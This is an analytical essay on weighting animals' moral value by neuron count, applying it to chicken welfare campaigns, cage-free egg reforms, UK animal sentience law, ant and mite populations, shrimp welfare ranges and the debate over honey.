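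Grilo's conclusion depends on the weight. At 0.332, the disabling pain alone equals about 90 minutes of such pain in a person, which plausibly outweighs the loss of 15.6 healthy minutes. At 1/390, all the annoying, hurtful and disabling pain together comes to less than ten minutes, so the emissions would do more harm even if every minute of that pain were as bad as losing a minute of healthy life. To reverse this, a second of excruciating pain would have to be about 50,000 times as bad as losing a healthy second. Grilo also counted an hour of a cow's pain the same as an hour of a chicken's, and giving the cow more weight would favour chicken further.

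In *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture* (2023), the economists Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden added animals' welfare to a model of the climate and the economy, and reached a result more favourable to beef. Beef's total cost to others exceeded poultry's only when they cut the animal welfare costs to 1% of their starting value and also multiplied climate damage by about 35. Their result depends on assuming that farmed animals' lives are worse than not existing. It also suggests that much of their disagreement with Grilo is about climate damage, since Grilo's figure comes from a high estimate of future heat deaths.

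### Moving a hen out of a cage

In the cage-free example from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, a hen gains a quarter of the negative part of her welfare range. If good and bad welfare extend equally far from zero, then

gain per hen per year = 0.25 × weight

in years of healthy human life. A weight of 0.332 gives 0.083 years, or about 30 days. A weight of 1/390 gives 0.00064 years, or between five and six hours. Rethink Priorities' own 90% range for chickens, from 0.002 to 0.869, stretches from about four hours to 79 days.

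With the formula, a cost-benefit analysis of a farm reform can include the animals, as Budolfson and Spears wanted. Suppose that a government values a healthy year of human life at $100,000, that a hen lays 288 eggs a year, and that keeping her in an aviary adds three cents to the cost of each egg. With proportional weighting, moving her out of the cage is worth about $64 a year, or 22 cents an egg, so the reform easily passes. At an exponent of 2, the benefit is less than a tenth of a cent per egg, and the reform fails. The benefit equals the cost at an exponent of about 1.34, where a chicken counts for roughly 1/2,900 of a person.

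Rethink Priorities' example uses an invented figure for how much the reform improves a hen's life, a quarter of the negative part of her range, and the real improvement might be much smaller. If it were only a twentieth, the benefit at an exponent of 1 would fall to about 4.5 cents an egg, which is still more than the cost. A supporter of neuron-count weighting therefore has a good case for cage-free eggs unless the exponent is well above 1 or the reform does very little for the hens.

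At a weight of 0.332, the reform in the original example is worth about $29 an egg. Few people would pay close to that, even if they say they care about hens. This may be a sign that the weight is too high, but what shoppers pay is poor evidence of how much a hen can feel, since people also buy cheap clothes from factories whose workers they would never agree to harm in person.

### Chicken campaigns and global health

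Charities that run corporate campaigns press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens or to improve conditions for chickens raised for meat. One company may buy from farms with millions of birds, so a successful campaign can help many animals per dollar. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, once estimated that if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a person's, these campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. On the same assumption, a 2022 model by Grilo gives about 5,000 times, and a 2020 model by Clare and Goth gives 30,000 to 45,000 times.

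Dividing by 390 leaves a factor of 13 to 115. On these estimates, someone who weights animals in proportion to neuron count should still fund chicken campaigns. The campaigns stop being the better choice only when the exponent exceeds about 1.4 on the lowest estimate or 1.8 on the highest.

Later estimates are much lower. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, an analysis by Grilo, estimates that campaigns for meat chickens are 168 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities that help people in poor countries, and that cage-free campaigns are 462 times as cost-effective. These figures include the weight of 0.332. Replacing it with 1/390 reduces them to 1.3 and 3.6 times.

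*Animal Welfare Observatory*, a newer evaluation by Animal Charity Evaluators, allows a rough check. It estimates that the Spanish group of that name helps about eight hens per dollar through its cage-free work, and about 48 meat chickens per dollar through its other main programme. Grilo's figures imply that GiveWell's top charities gain people about one healthy year per $100. If each hen benefits for a year and gains a quarter of a healthy year, as in Rethink Priorities' example, the hens' gain per dollar is about 200 times as large when hens and humans have equal moral weight. It is about half as large when a hen has 1/390 of a human's moral weight.

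The table shows how many times as much good the campaigns do per dollar as the best global health charities.

| Weight of a chicken | Older estimates | Grilo's later estimates, meat chickens and hens | Eight hens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 to 45,000 | 510 and 1,390 | 200 |
| 0.332 | 1,700 to 15,000 | 168 and 462 | 66 |
| 1/20 (a = 0.5) | 250 to 2,300 | 26 and 71 | 10 |
| 1/390 (a = 1) | 13 to 115 | 1.3 and 3.6 | 0.5 |
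| 1/150,000 (a = 2) | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.003 and 0.009 | 0.001 |

Campaigns come out ahead at every weight down to 1/20 and behind at an exponent of 2, on both the older and newer estimates. At an exponent of 1, they are clearly ahead on the older estimates, but the newer ones are too close to parity to show which option is better.

One reason for the drop is that future spending is expected to achieve less per dollar than past spending did. Saulius Šimčikas estimated that campaigns up to 2018 affected between 9.6 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar, with a median of 41. But those campaigns targeted the easiest companies first. Open Philanthropy thought an additional dollar would achieve only about a fifth as much as the average in his analysis, which would bring 41 down to about eight. It is therefore unfair to the health charities to compare the old average with what GiveWell's charities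 can do with their next dollar.

Assumptions about pain matter as much as the choice of exponent. Grilo had earlier estimated that the campaigns were about 1,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, using an intensity for disabling pain ten times as high as in his later estimate. For a chicken, a tenfold change in intensity has the same effect as moving the exponent by about 0.4. Disagreement about pain can therefore change the result more than the choice between exponents of 0.5 and 0.7.

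Critics sometimes exaggerate the risk that the campaigns could do less good than health charities by multiplying the most pessimistic value of every input. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being below some low value, the chance that all three are is one in 8,000. The critics have a stronger case about indirect effects. A child whom a charity saves from malaria may grow up to build a business, which favours the health charity, but will probably also eat chickens, which counts against it. The second effect matters much more if a chicken's moral weight is 0.332 than if it is 1/390.

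### Thirty to one

MacAskill calculated that humans have 30 times as many neurons as all farmed animals combined, which can seem to settle these questions in favour of people. According to Reason, he counted about 25 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cows, a billion pigs, a billion sheep and 100 billion farmed fish alive at any time. Fabiano's neuron counts give these animals a total of roughly 24 billion billion neurons, against nearly 700 billion billion for humanity, so the ratio is about right.

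The total doesn't show some differences between species. In Reflective Disequilibrium's figures for 2011, all the world's chickens have 0.76% as many neurons as humanity, and all its cows have 0.71%, but the cows' total brain mass is more than seven times the chickens'. A campaigner who weighted species by brain mass instead of neuron count would give cattle as a group much more weight than chickens, rather than nearly equal weight.

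MacAskill used the ratio to assess how good or bad the world is overall. He concluded that the weighted interests of farmed land animals are fairly small compared with people's, although the animals' well-being is clearly negative. By this ratio, even if all these animals lived at their worst possible welfare, people would offset it by averaging only about a thirtieth of their own best possible welfare.

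A charity instead needs to know how much good its next dollar can do. Suppose that a dollar could raise every farmed animal's welfare by 1% of its range, or every person's by 0.01%. At an exponent of 1, the animals' total gain would be more than three times the people's, even though people have 30 times the total weight. What a real dollar could do depends on how much it costs to help each group, which MacAskill's ratio doesn't measure. Similarly, wild fish have 17 times as many neurons as humanity by his count, but we know of hardly any way to help them.

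The 30-to-1 ratio also compares populations at one moment, which makes short-lived animals look less important if death itself is the harm. People kill about 69 billion chickens a year, which together have about 15 billion billion neurons. The roughly 60 million people who die each year have about 5 billion billion. If each death is bad in proportion to neuron count, a year's slaughter of chickens is about three times as bad as all human deaths that year. Most people who find the 30-to-1 ratio reassuring would reject this conclusion. They could answer that a person loses decades of life and a chicken only a few years at most, but then they need to count years as well as neurons.

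### Where the law draws a line

Neuron-count weighting gives some weight to every animal with neurons, but a statute has to specify which animals it covers. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers non-human vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses and squid, and decapods such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. It created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies might harm these animals. Ministers must respond to Parliament, but the Act doesn't ban any treatment of animals or specify how much their welfare should count.

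The original bill covered only vertebrates. The government added cephalopods and decapods after a 2021 review, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, of evidence for sentience, such as whether an animal weighs the risk of injury against a reward. The Act's coverage doesn't follow neuron count. *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* lists lobsters as having 100,000 neurons, about a ninth as many as honeybees, but the Act covers lobsters and not bees.

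A legal line between kinds of animals has practical advantages even if no such line exists in nature. People need to know in advance whether an act is illegal, and fishmongers, inspectors and courts can all tell a crab from a mussel without knowing anything about the animals' brains. A law based on an individual animal's neuron count would be unenforceable, because researchers have to dissolve the brain to count its neurons, and crowding alone can change a tilapia's count manyfold.

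Legislators can also make a line less arbitrary by attaching few consequences to it. Under the 2022 Act, including an animal by mistake takes up some of a committee's time, while excluding a sentient one could lead ministers to ignore serious suffering. This is a reason to set the line low and judge afterwards how much each animal's welfare should count. A criminal offence needs stronger evidence of sentience, because a mistake could send someone to prison for harming an animal that feels nothing. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime in England and Wales to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, covers only vertebrates unless ministers extend it.

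The UK's law on animal experiments starts protecting an unborn mammal or unhatched bird at the beginning of the last third of its development, and a young fish once it can feed itself. Laboratories need a definite date, whether or not a chick becomes sentient on a particular day. The government can change the date if the evidence changes.

Other legal lines have more to do with farming than with animals' minds. The US government applies the federal law on humane slaughter to cattle, pigs and sheep, but not to poultry or rabbits. By Fabiano's counts, a cutoff of a billion neurons would give the same result, since geese have 738 million, rabbits 494 million and pigs 2.2 billion. But weighting animals continuously by neuron count wouldn't justify leaving poultry out altogether. Even at an exponent of 1, a goose has about a third of a pig's weight, and Americans slaughter billions of chickens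 a year.

Recent changes have concerned both which animals are protected and how much protection they get. In December 2025 the UK government published an animal welfare strategy for England, in which it called boiling decapods alive an unacceptable way to kill them and promised guidance on other methods. It also proposed moving away from colony cages, the larger cages that replaced battery cages for hens, and early in 2026 it consulted on phasing them out. In the United States, the federal government sued California in July 2025 over its rules requiring cage-free eggs, arguing that they raised prices. British law already protects hens, so the decision about their cages depends on how much their welfare counts against the price of eggs.

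## Very small animals in very large numbers

A weight close to zero can still add up to an enormous total if enough animals have it. People who use the neuron-count formula therefore have to consider mites, ants and roundworms, which vastly outnumber us.

### Mites and ants

By one rough estimate, 1.5 to 2.5 million mites live on an adult's body. Nobody has counted a mite's neurons, but it presumably has at least as many as a roundworm, which has 302. If each mite has 302, together they have 450 to 750 million neurons, or 0.5% to 0.9% of the number in the person's brain. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, they would then have less than 1% of the person's moral weight.

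At an exponent of 0.5, each mite has about 1/17,000 of a person's moral weight, and together the mites count for 89 to 148 people. If a hot bath put them all in maximum discomfort for ten minutes, that would be as bad as putting about a hundred people in maximum discomfort for the same time. Doubt about whether mites feel anything reduces the total, but even with a 1% chance of sentience, their combined expected weight is about equal to their host's.

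The data on ants are better. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) reports an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Researchers scaled up from about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and corrected for ants in nests and treetops. Fayle and Klimes think the estimate is probably too low. One of the few studies to sample every layer of a forest canopy found 806 ants per square metre, compared with an average of 55 for tropical and subtropical canopies.

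The sometimes-used figure of 250,000 neurons per ant is too high. *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge* (Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg, 2021) reports cell counts from the dissolved brains of 32 species of bees, wasps and ants. *Ant brains* (Godfrey and Gronenberg) gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells for ants, and *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) gives about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant. If nearly all of these cells are neurons, the world's ants have 1.5 to 4.4 times as many neurons as humanity, rather than the roughly seven times implied by 250,000 per ant. Ants would therefore outweigh people in total even if moral weight were proportional to neuron count (an exponent of 1).

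An ant's neuron count also depends on what its brain is for. A fruit fly has about twice as many brain cells as one species of ant that weighs 13 times as much. Godfrey and Gronenberg think this is mainly because worker ants don't fly. Visual centres take up almost half of a fly's brain but only about 2% of a typical ant's, so without them the two insects might have similar counts. A hedonist has no obvious reason to give the fly twice the moral weight because it has more neurons for steering.

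Even smaller animals have more neurons in total. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, a group that includes insects, spiders and mites. About 95% are mites and springtails, the latter being tiny wingless relatives of insects. If each mite and springtail had only 302 neurons, together they would have four times as many as humanity. Grilo estimates that soil roundworms have 169 times as many as humanity.

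The table assumes two million mites per person, with 302 neurons each, and 90,000 neurons per ant.

| Exponent | Mites on one person, in people | All ants, relative to humanity | All soil roundworms, relative to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.188 | 51,000 | 190,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 0.5 | 120 | 2,600 | 2.9 million |
| 1 | 0.007 | 2.6 | 169 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000004 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

These figures treat every animal as sentient. Rethink Priorities' median probabilities of sentience are 0.23 for ants and 0.004 for roundworms. At an exponent of 1, multiplying by these probabilities reduces the ants' total to about 0.6 times humanity's and the roundworms' to about 0.7 times. At an exponent of 0.5, the ants' total is still about 590 times humanity's and the roundworms' about 11,000 times.

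### The rebugnant conclusion

Such totals could also affect which animals we should bring into existence. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, considers this question under classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most pleasure and the least pain in total. He adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose that a million people have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since everyone is nearly as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we eventually reach a vast population with one unit each. The total never falls, so a utilitarian must prefer the last population to the first. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

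Sebo replaces the barely happy people with ants. Given a choice between creating a population of people and a population of ants, we should create the ants if they would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. With an exponent of 1, the ants' total matches the people's at about 960,000 ants per person, if all are equally happy relative to what they can feel. With an exponent of 0.5, it does so at about 980 ants per person.

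Someone who denies that we have a duty to create happy beings can avoid this conclusion, but must still decide how much existing ants matter. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) imagine a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. If each ant suffers as badly as the neighbour would, relative to what it can feel, the colony's suffering is about ten times as bad as the neighbour's at an exponent of 1 and 10,000 times as bad at 0.5. The neighbour would also lose decades of life, while a worker ant might lose a year. Counting lost years could therefore favour saving the neighbour at an exponent of 1, but not at 0.5.

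### Accepting it

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory. He argues that self-interest, prejudice for our own species and insensitivity to large numbers would make it seem wrong to us even if it were right. This is a good reason to distrust our reaction, but it also weakens the case for exponents based on intuition, such as Tomasik's 2/5. Without such intuitions to narrow the range of exponents, the ants' total moral weight could be millions of times humanity's or a few millionths of it.

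Accepting the conclusion could also require drastic changes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that there are 10^19 insects, each with at least a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain. Their total capacity would be about 1,250 times humanity's. The insect count may be too high, since Rosenberg and colleagues give about the same number for all soil arthropods, most of which aren't insects. But even 5 × 10^17 insects would have more than 60 times humanity's capacity.

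Cities kill huge numbers of insects, so Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why we shouldn't raze London to save them. They complain that Sebo's practical advice, such as looking for policies that benefit both people and animals, is much too mild for someone who thinks insects' interests vastly outweigh ours. Readers who find razing London absurd can instead reject one of the premises, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say which response is right.

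### Cutoffs and steeper exponents

Restoring a cutoff is the simplest way to avoid these totals. A minimum of 200,000 neurons would exclude ants, mites and roundworms, but also lobsters, which British law recognises as sentient. It would also bring back the absurdity of treating animals just above and just below the cutoff very differently. A cutoff at sentience is easier to defend, but we don't know where it falls, so small animals still get some expected weight.

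Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to put a cutoff just below humans, based on reasoning or some other sophisticated ability. If our abilities give us priority over every other animal, beings with greater abilities, including future AI systems, could have priority over us for the same reason.

A higher exponent can keep these animals' total weight below humanity's without a cutoff. The ants' total falls below humanity's at an exponent of about 1.07, and the roundworms' at about 1.26. But at 1.26, a chicken has only about 1/1,800 of a person's weight, low enough that global health charities rank above chicken campaigns on Grilo's later estimates. An exponent above 1 also gives very large minds disproportionately high weight. Sebo compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much happiness from resources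 that utilitarians should give it everyone else's.

The size of the ants' total is also a bad reason to choose an exponent. If there were ten times as many ants, the exponent needed to keep their total below humanity's would rise from 1.07 to 1.24, although no ant would feel anything different. An exponent above 1 therefore needs evidence about how brains work.

### Small chances and small harms

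Sebo calls a further problem Pascal's bugging, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks for $10 and promises to return with a larger sum. You don't believe him, so he promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your confidence in him falls, maximising expected value eventually requires you to pay.

Microbes could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10^30 microbes, each with a one in ten billion chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a billionth of a person's welfare range. Their expected total welfare range would then equal that of 100 billion people. The neuron-count formula gives microbes no weight because they have no neurons, but someone who is even slightly unsure of the formula can't ignore them so easily.

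Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't help with ants, since a 23% chance of sentience isn't small. It also wouldn't help if ants definitely felt a millionth as much as people, because then there would be no small probability to ignore. And people have reason to care about some tiny risks. Grilo calculates that driving ten kilometres in Great Britain without a seat belt adds about a one in 73 million chance of a death. If we ignored such risks, we wouldn't bother with seat belts on short trips.

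Another response is to limit how much small harms can add up to. Suppose that n ants in pain count for n / (n + 1,000,000) of one person in agony. A million ants then count for half a person, and no number of ants counts for more than one. But if the world's other 20 quadrillion ants were already in pain, hurting another million would add almost nothing. Pouring boiling water on a nest in England would be less bad if more ants were in pain in Brazil. If the limit applied to people too, the millionth victim of a war would matter less than the first. Restricting it to small animals would require another cutoff for which animals are small enough.

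### Not knowing how to help

A more practical response is that we don't know how to improve insects' lives. Many small animals have large numbers of young, most of which die early, so creating more of them might increase suffering. Sebo also notes that people's survival may determine how many animals can live well in the distant future. For these reasons, he suspects that utilitarians needn't prioritize creating small animals in the near future, though they should consider small animals much more than they do.

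This response works only while we remain ignorant, and we already affect small animals. Farming and deforestation change how many exist, and Sebo suggests that a warmer climate might increase their numbers relative to large animals. If small animals have more expected welfare in total than people and other large animals, then whether climate change is good or bad would depend mainly on whether small animals' lives are good, which few people who say we can't help insects would accept.

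### How much a shrimp can feel

In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, Jim Buhler argued that even if shrimps and insects definitely feel pain, millions of mealworms might not suffer more than a pig on its way into a slaughterhouse, because the mealworms' feelings might be too weak. But he added that people who put pigs first would have to show that mealworms' feelings are that weak.

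Grilo's reply shows how much depends on welfare ranges. He compared a programme for more humane shrimp slaughter with GiveWell's top charities, using exponents from 0 to 2 for neuron count. He estimated that the programme had done between 0.0000017 and 1.7 million times as much good per dollar as the charities. By contrast, certainty that shrimps are sentient would only roughly triple Rethink Priorities' median probability of 0.31.

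The philosopher Derek Shiller replied that a reasonable initial chance of a larger range is enough to raise a shrimp's expected range, unless there is strong evidence against the larger range. For example, a 10% chance that a shrimp's range is a tenth of a person's makes its expected range at least 1% of a person's. Shiller accepted that shrimps' small brains are evidence, but thought they mainly raise the chance that shrimps feel nothing, rather than the chance that their feelings are weak.

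This stems from a disagreement about pain. Shiller was inclined to think that the badness of a pain depends on its role in the animal's mind, such as how strongly it grabs attention. Grilo thought of pain as more like a physical quantity, such as weight or charge, which could grow with the brain. He objected that on Shiller's view, a person the size of a galaxy would have the same welfare as anyone else. That doesn't seem absurd if the giant brain does exactly what an ordinary one does. Michael St. Jules suggested a middle position, on which an animal with a more detailed experience has more attention for a pain to grab. He suspected that no empirical fact could show whether this made the pain worse.

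Grilo also distrusted probabilities that people guess. Suppose that 60% of a group of seven-year-olds say that gravity weakens with the square of distance, 20% say with the 20th power, and 20% say with the 200th power. Averaging their answers gives a power of 45.2. We know that's nonsense because scientists have measured gravity, but nobody has measured a shrimp's welfare range. Grilo would instead give large welfare ranges extremely low probabilities. If a range could be 10^−100, 10^−10 or 1, he would give a range of 1 a probability of around 10^−100, which is far more confidence than the evidence can support.

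Buhler traced his disagreement with Shiller to what we should assume before looking at the evidence. We could treat all animals equally until we learn otherwise, but Buhler asked why we shouldn't treat all cells equally instead. Treating every brain equally gives an exponent of 0 and treating every neuron equally gives an exponent of 1, so we can't apply the rule without assuming the exponent it was supposed to help us find. He was drawn to letting each species' moral weight fall anywhere from 0 to about the human value, without saying which values are more likely. But then we couldn't say whether a chicken's pain matters a tenth or a millionth as much as a person's. He allowed that people who want more guidance might do better to start by counting every individual about equally.

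### Honey and bees

In summer 2025, the pseudonymous blog post *Don't Eat Honey* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) started a public argument about bees. It claimed that producing a kilogram of honey takes more than 200,000 days of bee life, compared with 23 days of chicken life for a kilogram of chicken and two days of cattle life for a kilogram of beef. The post cited Rethink Priorities' median estimate that bees suffer 7% as intensely as people, and a mean of about 15%. It assumed that a bee's life is a tenth as unpleasant as a chicken's, before adjusting for how intensely each can feel. It concluded that honey is more than 500 times as bad as chicken per kilogram, though Rethink Priorities' medians for the two animals give about 190 times.

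One critic on the forum LessWrong thought the 15% figure was too high by many orders of magnitude and wrote, "At the very least use some kind of neuron basis." But with weight proportional to neuron count (an exponent of 1) and the post's other assumptions unchanged, honey is still nearly four times as bad as chicken per kilogram, and about three times as bad as beef if a cow's days are as unpleasant as a chicken's. Honey becomes better than chicken only at exponents above about 1.24. Another commenter defended radical uncertainty and offered 1% as a rough guess for bees, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4 and makes honey about 100 times as bad as chicken.

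Comparing honey and chicken by the kilogram is misleading because people usually eat much less honey. Someone who eats one kilogram of honey and 20 of chicken a year does more harm through the chicken if moral weight is proportional to neuron count (an exponent of 1), but more through the honey under Rethink Priorities' median estimates. The first critic also objected to adding up hours of experience at all. That objection challenges the post's conclusion more seriously than weighting bees by neuron count does, because honey is still worse than chicken per kilogram under that weighting.

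Bentham's Bulldog pointed to winters that kill about 30% of hives, stressful transport and beekeepers who take too much honey. Linch replied in *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* that farmed bees probably have good lives, and that avoiding honey wouldn't help them much even if they didn't. A colony can abandon a bad hive, although some beekeepers clip the queen's wings to prevent this. If Linch is right that bees have good lives, giving them more weight strengthens the case for eating honey. Neuron counts can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure whether a bee's life is good or bad.
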